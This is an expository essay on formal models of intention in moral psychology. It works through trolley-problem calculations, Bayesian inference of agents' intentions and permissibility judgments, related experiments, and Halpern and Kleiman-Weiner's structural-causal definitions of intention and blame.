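Halpern and Pearl's test for actual causes identifies which events an effect depended on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues adapt it to identify which foreseen events an agent's choice depended on. The third condition of their definition excludes irrelevant events from the intention, just as a clause in Halpern and Pearl's test excludes a sneeze from the cause of a fire.

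"Removing" a node could mean several things, and the thesis also uses the word "fixing". Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds the wording a little ambiguous and replaces it with a procedure that takes one node at a time, starting from the end of the graph. The procedure forbids the node the value it has in F, whatever values its parents take, and leaves the equations after it unchanged. It then finds the best policy again. If the policy has changed, the agent intended that node's value.

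### The switch case, node by node

This table applies Ashton's procedure to the switch case.

| What the modeller rules out | Throw | Leave | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.95 | 1 | Throw |
| The one person's death | 5.95 | 1 | Throw |
| The trolley hitting the one | 5.95 | 1 | Throw |
| The five surviving | −0.05 | 1 | Leave |
| The trolley missing the five | −0.05 | 1 | Leave |
| The trolley taking the side track | 0.95 | 1 | Leave |

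The bystander intends to save the five, because he would not throw the switch if they were going to die anyway. The one person's death is a side effect, because the bystander would still throw the switch if that person could not die.

He also intends the steps on the way, because any one of the last three changes would alter his choice. Strictly speaking, each of those nodes is therefore a smallest set by itself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat all the nodes for the fate of the five as intended, so a user of the definition has to collect all the smallest sets instead of choosing one. Ashton's procedure collects them automatically.

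Testing nodes one at a time can miss what someone intends, however. Ashton's main example is a man who puts a bomb on his own aeroplane to collect the insurance. If the insurer could not pay, he would go shopping instead, so he intends the payout. But if he has two insurance policies, either of which would be worth the crime, ruling out one payout leaves him the other. He plants the bomb anyway, so the procedure implies that he intends neither payout. The 2015 definition handles this case better because it allows sets of nodes. Removing both payouts changes his choice and removing only one does not, so the pair is a smallest set. Kleiman-Weiner thinks such cases are very common, since people usually have several reasons for what they do.

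A more serious difficulty is that the bomber does not intend the passengers' deaths by this definition, since he would plant the bomb even if they were sure to survive. A jury in England and Wales could still convict him of murder, because it may find the necessary intention if death was virtually certain and he knew it. Ashton adds a second category, oblique intent, for side effects of this kind. Double effect would not excuse the bomber either, because an insurance payout is not a proportionate reason for killing the passengers.

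### The loop case: intending to hit but not to kill

In the loop diagram, the trolley's collision with the man kills him and stops the trolley before it reaches the five. With nothing ruled out, the scores are the same as in the switch case, 4.95 for throwing the switch and 1 for leaving it.

The first case rules out the man's death. The trolley still hits him and stops, everyone survives, and throwing the switch scores 5.95. The bystander would still throw it, so he does not intend the man's death.

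If the trolley could not hit the man, it would run round the loop and kill the five. Throwing the switch would then score 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, while leaving it would score 1. The bystander would leave it alone, so he intends the trolley to hit the man.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues accept both results: the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. Their definition can separate the two events, even though one never happens without the other in this diagram, because it attaches intentions to nodes and the hit and the death have a node each. Many logics of intention have trouble separating such events. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a logic goes wrong if it implies that anyone who intends one thing also intends whatever he believes to be equivalent to it, because foreseen side effects then become intended.

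This result raises the problem of closeness. The doctrine forbids intending harm, but according to the calculation, the bystander doesn't intend the man's death, which is the worst harm in the story. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that an intention to harm could explain why people find the loop case less permissible than the switch case, so they must be counting the hit as the harm. But the diagram gives the hit no disvalue of its own, because the man's utility node depends on whether he dies. Someone has to add the judgment that being hit by a trolley is bad in itself, or draw the hit and the death as a single node, which changes what the bystander counts as intending.

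The definition gives the same answer about the push in the footbridge case: the bystander intends the collision but not the death.

### The side-side track

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues invented a third layout to test the requirement that intentions be forward-looking. One person stands on the main track and five stand on the side track. The side track has its own switch, which can divert the trolley onto an empty "side-side" track. A bystander throws the first switch, turning the trolley away from the one person and towards the five.

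Throwing the first switch looks monstrous on its own, but it makes sense if the agent is about to throw the second, which would save everybody. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to find the first throw permissible when she intends the second and impermissible when she does not. A program that checked one action at a time would miss this difference, because counting the lives lost or saved by the first throw requires knowing what she plans to do next.

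The diagram has two decision nodes, and a policy must cover both.

| Policy | As the case stands | The one dies regardless | The five die regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw neither switch | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Throw only the first | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Throw both | 5.90 | 4.90 | 0.90 |

(Throwing only the second switch is never best, since the trolley does not reach it.)

As the case stands, she should throw both switches. If the person on the main track were going to die regardless, she would throw neither, because it would be better to leave the trolley on that track. So she intends to save that person. If the five were going to die regardless, she would throw only the first switch and save the one. So she also intends to save the five.

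This case has at least two smallest sets, one for each group of people. Combining them would break the third condition, because either part is enough to change the policy. The several smallest sets in the switch case were steps in a single rescue, but here they are reasons for different parts of the plan. She throws the first switch to save the one person and the second to save the five. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report both rescues as intended, which fits common sense but again requires collecting the sets.

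She also intends the second throw. Without that option, she would get 5 for doing nothing or 0.95 for sending the trolley into the five, so she would not throw the first switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes the intention with which someone acts from an intention for the future. The side-side calculation identifies both her purpose in throwing the first switch and her plan to throw the second.

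### The small cost of acting

Several of the results depend on the 0.05 penalty for throwing a switch, which the published diagrams leave out.

In the loop case with the hit ruled out, five people die whether or not the bystander throws the switch. Without the charge, both options score 1, so throwing the switch is still among the best policies and the definition no longer shows that he intends the hit. The same problem arises twice in the side-side track case. If the one person dies regardless, throwing both switches ties with throwing neither, at 5 each. If the five die regardless, throwing both ties with throwing only the first, at 1 each.

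Any penalty above 0 and below 0.5 lives per switch gives the same answers in all three cases. The penalty reflects the reasonable assumption that people do not pull levers for no reason. In their later definition, which uses structural equations, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count a tie as enough, so the penalty is no longer essential.

Which option carries the penalty matters more. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues apply it to any departure from a default, and in the trolley cases the default is to do nothing. Suppose the switch in the loop case is already set towards the man, and the bystander leaves it there so that the trolley will hit him and stop. Doing nothing now carries no penalty and scores 5, while moving the switch scores 0.95. With the hit ruled out, doing nothing scores 1 and moving the switch still scores 0.95. The bystander would do nothing in both cases, so under the model he no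 longer intends the trolley to hit the man, even though he does nothing precisely because it will. He still intends to save the five, since he would move the switch if they would die whatever he did.

The difference between acting and refraining is a weakness in the definition, though some people may welcome it. It comes from a penalty of one-twentieth of a life, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues included to represent defaults. This penalty changes whether a means counts as intended, even though the man's purpose stays the same.

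### Whether people maximise expected utility

Every step so far assumes that the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Ashton calls this a strong assumption, because people may have limited rationality and their utilities may be unknown. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner raise a similar doubt about their own later definition, writing that agents do not really "have" complete probabilities and utilities. They suggest trying other decision rules, such as maximin, where the agent chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best.

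A different decision rule can lead to a different plan even when the agent's values stay the same. Suppose the second switch on the side-side track has a 10% chance of failing, in which case the five die. Throwing both switches then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.10 = 5.4, against 5 for throwing neither, so someone who maximises expected utility throws both. Someone following maximin compares the worst cases, 0.9 for throwing both and 5 for throwing neither, and throws neither. An onlooker who assumes that everyone maximises expected utility will explain the second person's choice by his values, and may conclude that he wanted the one person dead when he was only being careful. Kleiman-Weiner's thesis partly addresses this by allowing for risk-averse and risk-seeking agents, but they still maximise an adjusted utility.

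The assumption helps rule out accidents. In a story by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him becomes so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but given what he believed, running over a stranger was not his best option, so he did not intend it. But people also deliberately do things that are not their best option. In Kleiman-Weiner's example of a branching track, the best route is hard to work out in time, and a hurried person might reasonably choose a slightly worse one. His intentions then cannot be inferred from the best policy.

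Bratman raises a deeper objection in *Two Faces of Intention*, where he rejects the idea that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs. "We are planning creatures," he writes, and people often settle in advance what they will do. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he adds that people with limited time and attention need plans that resist reconsideration. This seems to fit ordinary usage. In *Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) list degree of commitment as one of the three criteria people use to tell intentions from desires.

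Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' definition meets their five requirements as stated, but it derives intention entirely from utilities and beliefs, and nothing in it makes an intention last. If circumstances change, the best policy changes and the old intention is gone. People give up their intentions less readily. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, studied how people commit themselves when their desires conflict. An earlier conference version, *Intention beyond Desire*, reports four signs of commitment that appeared only in the human players. For instance, they stuck with a plan despite setbacks and avoided paths that might tempt them to change it.

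Someone might set out for one café and meet a roadblock that makes another the better choice. If he keeps going to the first, he clearly intends to get there. But the best policy, recomputed at the roadblock, would be to go to the second, so the definition would not explain what he is doing.

Kleiman-Weiner has a partial answer. He built the model to describe how onlookers infer intentions, and he takes no position on whether deciders perform these calculations themselves. Onlookers therefore need only expect people to act roughly as maximisers, and the model can allow for onlookers' uncertainty about what the agent values. This defence does not cover another use he suggests for the work, giving artificial agents intentions that people can audit and constrain with rules such as double effect. An auditor needs to know what the machine is aiming at, so the assumption of maximising would have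 to be true of the machine itself.

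## Predicting permissibility judgments from inferred intentions

The calculations so far assumed that the modeller knew exactly what the agent valued. Onlookers rarely know this, so when they see someone throw a switch, they have to infer what he cared about. In the second half of their 2015 model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe how an onlooker could do this, and then use the inferred intention to predict whether people will call the act permissible.

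An onlooker can draw very different conclusions about a person from the same act. Suppose Hank diverts a trolley away from one stranger and towards two. The onlooker may suspect that he wanted the two dead, because few decent reasons would explain this choice. If the one person is instead Hank's brother, most of that suspicion disappears, because Hank probably acted to save him. The onlooker has to infer Hank's desires, the norm he follows and his intention together, since a conclusion about any one of them affects how plausible different conclusions about the others are.

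### The observer's prior

The observer starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for what people are like before seeing this particular act. The value an agent places on the survival of the people on a given track is

D = n × k × e

Here n is the number of people on the track. The sign k is 1 if the agent wants them to live and −1 if he wants them dead. The last factor, e, is drawn from an exponential distribution and stands for everything the model leaves out, such as mistakes in judging the situation.

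Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues settled on a 0.1 probability that the agent wants as many people dead as possible. If he doesn't, there is a separate 0.05 probability for each track that he wants the people on it dead. The probability that he wants nobody dead is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81.

The prior also covers two norms. With probability 0.55, the agent believes that loved ones should count for more and values his brother as much as 30 strangers. Otherwise, he values all lives equally, including his brother's.

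### Bayes' rule and rejection sampling

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of intention (I), desires (D) and norm (N) once the observer has seen the action (A):

P(D, N, I | A) = P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I) / P(A)

From left to right, the numerator contains the prior, the chance that an agent with those desires and that norm would form the intention, and the chance that the intention would produce the action. The denominator is the overall probability of the action across every kind of agent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues could not calculate it analytically, so they estimated the answer by *rejection sampling*:

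1. Draw an agent's desires and norm at random from the prior.
2. Put the resulting utilities into the influence diagram.
3. Find the agent's best policy, and use the node-removal definition to find what he intends.
4. If the policy includes the action that the observer saw, keep this imaginary agent. If not, discard him.
5. Repeat many times. The share of the remaining agents who intend harm is the estimated probability that the real one did.

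For strangers on a simple side track, one can work out the result by hand. Write 5v1 for five people on the main track and one on the side track, and 1v5 for the reverse. The random multipliers sometimes lead a well-meaning agent to value one stranger above five, and with exponential noise this happens one time in six. Leaving out the small cost of throwing the switch, 1,000 imaginary agents divide up as follows:

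| Whom the agent wants dead | Agents | Throw the switch in 5v1 | Throw the switch in 1v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 812 | 677 | 135 |
| Everybody | 102 | 17 | 85 |
| Only those on the side track | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Only those on the main track | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 737 | 263 |

In 5v1, 60 of the 737 agents who throw the switch (8%) want the person on the side track dead. In 1v5, the figure is 128 of 263 (49%). The observer starts with the same opinion of people in both cases but becomes far more suspicious of those who throw the switch in 1v5.

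The noise strongly affects the 1v5 figure. Without the noise, a well-meaning agent would never turn the trolley onto the five, so the observer would be certain that anyone who did so meant to kill.

### The permissibility formula

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues predict permissibility from the probability of intended harm and the number of lives saved minus the number lost. They pass each through an S-shaped curve, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

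S(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (x − b)))

The constant b sets where the curve crosses one half, and a sets how steeply it rises. For the intention term, x is 1 minus the probability of intended harm, with a = 7 and b = 0.7. For the lives term, x is the net number of lives saved, with a = 0.3 and b = 0. The prediction is a weighted sum:

permissibility = 0.8 × intention term + 0.2 × lives term

Suppose an observer sees a 0.1 probability that the agent intended harm, and the act saves four lives on balance.

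- The intention term is S(0.9) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 0.80.
- The lives term is S(4) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77.
- The prediction is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.80.

The model therefore predicts that about 80% of people will call the act permissible.

The intention curve falls steeply, from 0.89 when the observer is sure that the agent meant no harm to 0.50 when the probability of intended harm is 0.3 and 0.20 when it is 0.5. The lives curve is much flatter. Going from four net lives saved to four net lives lost lowers the lives term from 0.77 to 0.23, which lowers the prediction by only 0.11 after weighting. When an act kills more people than it saves, most of the predicted fall in permissibility therefore has to come from the observer's growing suspicion that the agent is malicious.

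The next table combines the prior and the formula for four cases, again leaving out the cost of throwing the switch. B is the agent's brother, so 5vB means five strangers are on the main track and the brother is on the side track.

| Case | Probability of intended harm | Probability that the agent favours loved ones | Predicted permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5v1 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 5vB | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
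| Bv5 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 1v5 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

Five strangers die in both Bv5 and 1v5, but the probability that the agent intended harm is about a third as high in Bv5, where he saves his brother. Statisticians call this *explaining away*, because once one cause accounts for what happened, the others become less likely. The observer also learns about norms, since saving the brother raises the probability that the agent favours loved ones from 0.55 to 0.78, and sacrificing him lowers it to 0.29.

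### The experiment with 11 track configurations

To test these predictions, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother. They used every combination with a single person on at least one track, which gave 11 configurations. In the trials they reported, the agent, Hank, always threw the switch.

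After each story, participants answered three yes-or-no questions: whether it was morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch, whether he threw it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track. They then placed Hank's beliefs on a slider from "all lives should be valued equally" to "only loved ones should be valued".

Participants found the act more permissible the more people it saved and the fewer it killed. For a given number saved, they found killing the brother less permissible than killing a stranger. They found saving the brother less permissible as the number of people sacrificed for him grew. In every configuration, they were more likely to think that Hank acted to save people than to kill them. They attributed an intention to kill most often when the act killed at least as many people as it saved, or when it killed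 the brother.

The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues count five free parameters: the two probabilities of wanting people dead, the probability of favouring loved ones, the number of strangers the brother is worth, and the weight of 0.8. Several of these made little difference, and a version with only three parameters still reached R = 0.95.

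The fit is less impressive given that the model has nine adjustable numbers for 39 data points. The data points are average judgments, 11 of permissibility, 22 of intention and 6 of norms (only the configurations with a brother have these). The adjustable numbers are the five free parameters plus four constants in the two S-shaped curves. The overall correlation also pools different questions. People nearly always attribute good intentions more readily than murderous ones, so a model could achieve a fairly high correlation just by getting the typical answer to each question right. The published graph of permissibility judgments includes predictions from intention alone and from lives alone, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give no separate fit for either.

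A larger gap is that the experiment never varied whether the harm was a means to the rescue, a distinction central to the doctrine of double effect. It varied numbers and kinship, but all 11 configurations used the ordinary side track, where the death contributes nothing to the rescue. A participant who suspected Hank of intending harm therefore suspected him of wanting somebody dead. In the loop case, even a well-meaning bystander intends the trolley to hit the person on the track, as a means of saving the others. The formula treats both as intended harm, but the experiment tested it only on the first.

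Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier work by John Mikhail, a legal scholar who studies moral psychology, for evidence that permissibility drops from the switch case to the loop case. The model predicts this drop if being hit counts as harm. It also makes a much stronger prediction, which they did not test. If an observer is certain that harm was intended, the intention term is almost 0 and predicted permissibility in the loop case falls to about 0.16. If only the death counts as harm, the prediction stays at about 0.81, so the problem of closeness makes a difference of about 65 percentage points.

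### Three larger studies

Kleiman-Weiner ran bigger tests for his 2018 thesis, using a different formula for combining intentions with consequences. The first repeated the brother experiment with 202 participants and added versions in which Hank leaves the switch alone. In every configuration, people judged leaving it alone more permissible than throwing it. In the model, the brother was now worth 10 strangers instead of 30, though both are well above five, the largest group on any track.

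In the second study, 198 people judged the side-side track, where a second switch can send the trolley to an empty siding. Kleiman-Weiner told them the chance that this second switch was broken (0%, 40%, 90% or 100%) and that Hank knew it. Participants judged throwing the first switch less permissible as the expected number of deaths rose. Those who thought Hank did not mean to kill anyone also expected him to throw the second switch, as the planning model predicts. Participants saw him as a risk-taker if he threw the first switch and as cautious if he did not. They were generally lenient about inaction, but condemned it strongly when the second switch was certain to work and Hank could have saved everybody.

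In the third study, which had 245 participants, Hank owned the train company, and equipment worth over 20 million dollars sat on one of the tracks. The study tested whether people would infer a selfish motive in place of other intentions. When Hank diverted the trolley away from one man and the equipment and onto five men, participants inferred that he wanted to protect his property, not to save the one or kill the five. The effects on permissibility judgments were slight, though participants generally judged Hank's choice less permissible when the equipment was present.

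The model has four free parameters and fitted 288 averaged answers across 58 dilemmas with R = 0.95. Kleiman-Weiner compared it with a 96-parameter statistical model that predicted each kind of answer directly from features of the story, such as the number of people on each track. He split the data in half 100 times, each time fitting both models to one half and testing them on the other. On the unseen half, his model reached R = 0.94 and the statistical model reached 0.71.

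This is good evidence that the model was not just memorising 288 numbers. It is weaker evidence that the model works because it infers intentions, since the rival model also lacked any account of planning or of how one motive can explain away another. The unseen answers also came from the same families of stories as the answers used for fitting. None of the three studies used the loop track, so they too left out harm as a means.

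### The presumption of good intentions

The observer's prior makes good intentions far more likely than bad ones. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, tested that assumption more directly. They gave each adult one of three versions of the switch case. One omitted Hank's reasons, one stated that he meant to save the five, and one stated that he meant to kill the one. If people presume good intentions, they should judge the version without reasons the same way as the version with the stated good intention.

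When the story gave no reasons for the act, 98.3% of participants thought that the agent acted to save the five, compared with 98.1% of those who had read that he did. Similar shares of the two groups judged the act permissible, at 71.7% and 77.8% respectively. Intentions clearly matter, since the share fell to 49.1% when participants read that he wanted the victim dead, but about half still judged the act permissible. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that an act can be permissible even when the person does it for bad reasons.

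Another possible explanation for the 98.3% is that throwing the switch is itself evidence of good will, since someone who wanted to see people die could have done nothing and watched the trolley kill five. Levine and colleagues therefore reversed the numbers, so that throwing the switch saved one person and killed five. Even then, 94.7% of participants who had no information about the agent's reasons thought he acted to save the one, but only 29.8% judged the act permissible.

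These figures raise a difficulty for the 2015 formula. In the hand calculation above, predicted permissibility for 1v5 is 0.22, which is not far from 29.8%. But that prediction relies on a 49% probability of intended harm, and only 5.3% of these participants chose the murderous explanation. With 0.053 in the formula instead, predicted permissibility rises to 0.73. People seem to have condemned the act because it led to a net loss of four lives, without thinking that the agent intended harm.

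The wording of the questions may explain part of the mismatch. Levine and colleagues made participants choose between saving the one and killing the five, whereas Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked about each separately, so people could answer yes to both. A forced choice doesn't show which participants suspected a mixed motive, but there would have to be many of them to account for a gap of this size.

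Levine and colleagues found the same presumption in children aged three to six. In their story, a girl puts up a gate that stops a squirrel from eating five children's cookies but sends it to eat another child's cookie. When the story left out her reasons, 66% of the children denied that she made the one child sad on purpose. The figure was 60% when the story included a good intention and 14% when it included a bad one. Most of the children lived in one county in New Jersey and came from fairly stable homes, and the researchers note that regular exposure to deliberate harm might produce a different prior.

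Levine and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Joshua Knobe's finding that people call bad side effects intentional more readily than good ones. They point out that Knobe's agent announces that he does not care about the side effect, so people learn something about him. Knobe's effect is also much weaker when people are asked whether the agent had the *intention* of causing harm rather than whether he caused it *intentionally*.

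### Later evidence

A more recent experiment did vary whether the harm was a means. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write everyday dilemmas from causal graphs. In one version of each story the harm lay on the path from the action to the good result, and in another it was a side effect. They also varied whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to stop someone else from causing it. One hundred people rated 10 of the scenarios, all with mild harms and benefits.

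Making the harm a means raised ratings of intention by 0.19 points and lowered permissibility by 0.09. Both effects are in the direction the 2015 model predicts, but the effect on permissibility is small. Making the harm avoidable lowered permissibility by 0.24 points, more than twice as much. Harm through action was rated slightly more permissible than harm through inaction, contrary to Fränken and colleagues' expectation and to the pattern in Kleiman-Weiner's studies.

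The stories may partly explain the weak effects. In one, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of the space "as a means" to improving it. But the residents' disappointment does not help improve the park. The renovation would go just as well if they were all on holiday, so by the intervention test the harm is a side effect mislabelled as a means. Fränken and colleagues report that GPT-4 struggled to distinguish means from side effects, and that they had to supervise that stage by hand. They attribute the weak effects mainly to other features of the stories, such as readers assuming that someone else would have renovated the park if Noor had not.

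Engelmann and Waldmann, in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, found that people's judgments of whether an action is justified depend on the ratio of people helped to people harmed. The 2015 formula instead uses the difference, so its lives term is the same for saving 5 by killing 1 as for saving 104 by killing 100. The 11 configurations could not have revealed this problem because one of the tracks always had a single person on it, so ranking the cases by ratio or by difference gives the same order.

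Some changes in judgment between trolley cases may have little to do with inferred intentions. *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems* (2025) attributes such changes in three experiments to a response bias, a general lean towards one answer over the other. If that is right, a drop in judged permissibility from the switch case to the loop case would not by itself show that people had inferred a worse intention. Researchers would also have to measure the inferred intentions in both cases.

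No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the permissibility formula on the loop case. The most similar recent model predicts responsibility judgments instead. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg showed people animations in which a red figure tries to reach a star in time while a blue figure moves boxes into or out of its way. Their model infers whether blue meant to help or hinder, simulates what red would have done without blue, and takes a weighted sum of the two results. This combination predicted responsibility judgments best in all three experiments.

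The animations separate intention from causal contribution, which the trolley experiments did not. In one, blue tries to block red, but red reaches the star anyway, and people hardly hold blue responsible for red's success. In another, blue blocks red, but red would have run out of time anyway, and people blame blue less than when red would otherwise have reached the star. Permissibility judgments may not follow the same pattern, since people can make them before they know what difference an act will make.

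## Intention in structural causal models, for people and for AI agents

In 2018, three years after the influence-diagram model, Kleiman-Weiner and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern redefined intention using structural equations. They dropped the earlier model's single best foreseen outcome and let the agent be unsure of anything, including how the world works. They also defined blame separately from intention, so a person can be to blame for a death he did not intend. Researchers who study AI agents later adopted and revised their definition of intention.

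### Guaranteeing an outcome

The definitions start from the agent's *epistemic state*, which consists of the causal settings he considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility for every way things could turn out. A causal setting is a structural causal model plus a context, so the agent can be uncertain about the equations as well as the facts. The expected utility of an action, written EU below, is now an average across these settings.

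An agent intends an action itself if he has at least two options and no other option has a higher expected utility. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber who realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that he has no other option at that moment, so he does not intend to let go. Whether someone who acts at gunpoint intends the action depends on whether the modeller lists refusing and being shot as an option.

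Intending an outcome is harder to define. We ask whether the agent would still have acted if his action had made no difference to the outcome. To test this, we let him choose a different action but set the outcome to the value it would have had under the original one. If he no longer has a reason to prefer the original action, he was acting for the sake of that outcome.

Suppose an agent does a, and let REF(a) be the *reference set*, the alternatives with which the modeller compares a. The agent intends to affect a set of outcomes O if there is a set O′, containing O and possibly more, that meets two conditions:

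1. If we guarantee O′, some alternative in REF(a) has an expected utility at least as high as EU(a).
2. Guaranteeing only part of O′, or nothing, leaves every alternative in REF(a) worse than a.

In the switch case, suppose each death counts as −1. Pulling the lever then scores −1 and leaving it scores −5. If we guarantee that the five survive, leaving the lever scores 0, so the bystander no longer has a reason to pull it. He therefore intends to affect what happens to the five. If we instead guarantee that the one dies, leaving the lever scores −6 and he still pulls it. Guaranteeing both produces a tie at −1, but guaranteeing the survival of the five is enough to remove his reason, so condition 2 excludes the death of the one from what he intends.

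With the same track layout, the bystander does intend the death of the man on the side track if that man is about to blow up ten other people. Pulling the lever still scores −1, but leaving it scores −15. Leaving it would score −6 if only the man's death were guaranteed, −10 if only the survival of the five were guaranteed, and −1 if both were. The smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that makes leaving the lever as good as pulling it therefore includes the man's death, so the bystander intends it. In the loop case, as in the 2015 model, he intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend the man's death, provided that the model has separate variables for the hit and the death.

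Because condition 1 accepts a tie, one earlier result changes. In the version of the loop case where the switch already points towards the man, the bystander who leaves it alone now intends the collision, since guaranteeing the collision makes moving the switch exactly as good as leaving it. This improvement is lost if moving the switch takes any effort at all, because the tie breaks and the bystander no longer intends the collision.

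### Louis's bomb

Condition 1 allows O′ to contain more than O because people often act for several reasons. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. In one version, Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and nothing from Sibella's death. In another, he gains 50 from each death. Leaving aside the risk of jail, planting the bomb is worth 100 to him in both versions. The table shows what he would get by not planting it.

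| Deaths we guarantee | 100 for Rufus | 50 for each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

When Louis cares only about killing Rufus, guaranteeing Rufus's death removes Louis's reason to plant the bomb. He therefore intends to kill Rufus, and Sibella's death is a side effect. When he wants both dead, guaranteeing only one death leaves him 50 short of 100, so he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. He intends both deaths because the pair is the smallest set that, if guaranteed, brings him to 100 and removes his reason to plant the bomb. Checking each death separately would have implied that he intended neither.

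Louis also loses 200 if he goes to jail, and the chance of jail is 30%, so planting the bomb is worth 100 − 60 = 40 to the Louis who wants both dead. A guarantee of either death is now worth 50 to him, more than the bomb. Each death is therefore a smallest set by itself, and he still intends both.

So far the definition identifies only which variables an agent is trying to affect. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies during the operation, she did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if he intends to affect the variable, thinks his action might produce that value, and expects no other value it might produce to be better. The surgeon intends survival even if she thinks death more likely. When the best outcome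 is very unlikely, "hopes" is again a better word than "intends", and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider counting every reasonably good outcome, such as ten years of remission, as intended.

### How the reference set changes what counts as intended

The obvious reference set, every other action open to the agent, can give strange results. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and running any programme costs him 1.

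| Option | Schools | Clinics | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Daniel chooses programme 1. Suppose the reference set contains both alternatives. With the five schools guaranteed, programme 2 is worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so he would switch to it. With only the four clinics guaranteed, programme 2 is worth 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, so he would not switch. Since guaranteeing the schools is enough to make him switch, the definition implies that he doesn't intend to support any clinics. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools gives him 5 and guaranteeing the clinics gives him 4. He would need both guaranteed to match the 8 he gets from programme 1, so he intends to support both the schools and the clinics.

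Adding an alternative to the reference set can mean that an outcome no longer counts as intended. Suppose Louis could also have poisoned the lunch, with the same deaths and the same risk. If the reference set includes the poison, it contains an alternative as good as the bomb before we guarantee any outcomes. Condition 2 then fails for every set of outcomes, so by this definition Louis intends neither death. A killer should still count as intending to kill when he has a second, equally good method, so the modeller has to leave the poison out.

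Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend comparing an action mainly with a natural default, such as doing nothing, but they sometimes want other alternatives considered too. In their example, a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10 to his score, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and making a rescue subtracts 1. He saves George, which scores 9, because saving the other two scores only 8.5. If his action is compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If it is compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to spare his shoes, because he would have saved the two men if his shoes had been safe either way.

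This example raises a problem for using the definition in a moral rule. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include the rescue of Tom and Jim because society regards it as the moral choice. The modeller then uses a moral judgment to work out the agent's intentions, but double effect is supposed to use those intentions to reach a moral judgment.

The same choice arises in a trolley case. Suppose a bystander could stop the trolley by parking his car across the line, but diverts it onto one man to avoid losing the car. With the same values as for the shoes, and counting no effort for pulling the lever, diverting the trolley saves five people and scores 50. Using the car saves all six but loses the car and takes the effort of a rescue, so it scores 60 − 10.5 − 1 = 48.5. If we compare his act only with doing nothing, he intends to save the five. If we compare it with using the car, he intends to spare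 the car. He does not intend the man's death in either comparison. The doctrine condemns him because it also requires him to look for a less harmful way of reaching the same end, and no definition of intention can replace that requirement.

### Blame for a death nobody intended

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame as a number between 0 and 1 and leave intention out of it. Let δ be how much more likely a bad outcome is under the chosen action than under some alternative, with a minimum of 0. Let c be the extra cost to the agent of taking that alternative, also with a minimum of 0. The degree of blameworthiness relative to the alternative is

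δ × (N − c) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any action. The larger N is, the less the agent's costs reduce his blame. His overall degree of blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest value across all the alternatives.

In the switch case, the one person is certain to die if the bystander pulls the lever and certain to live if he does not, so δ = 1. If leaving the lever alone would cost the bystander nothing extra, c = 0 and his blameworthiness for the death is 1, the maximum, even though he did not intend it. If he had done nothing, he would have been just as blameworthy for the deaths of the five. The measure applies to one outcome at a time, so a high score does not mean that he should have acted differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that many people would call him "responsible" for the death but would not blame him for it.

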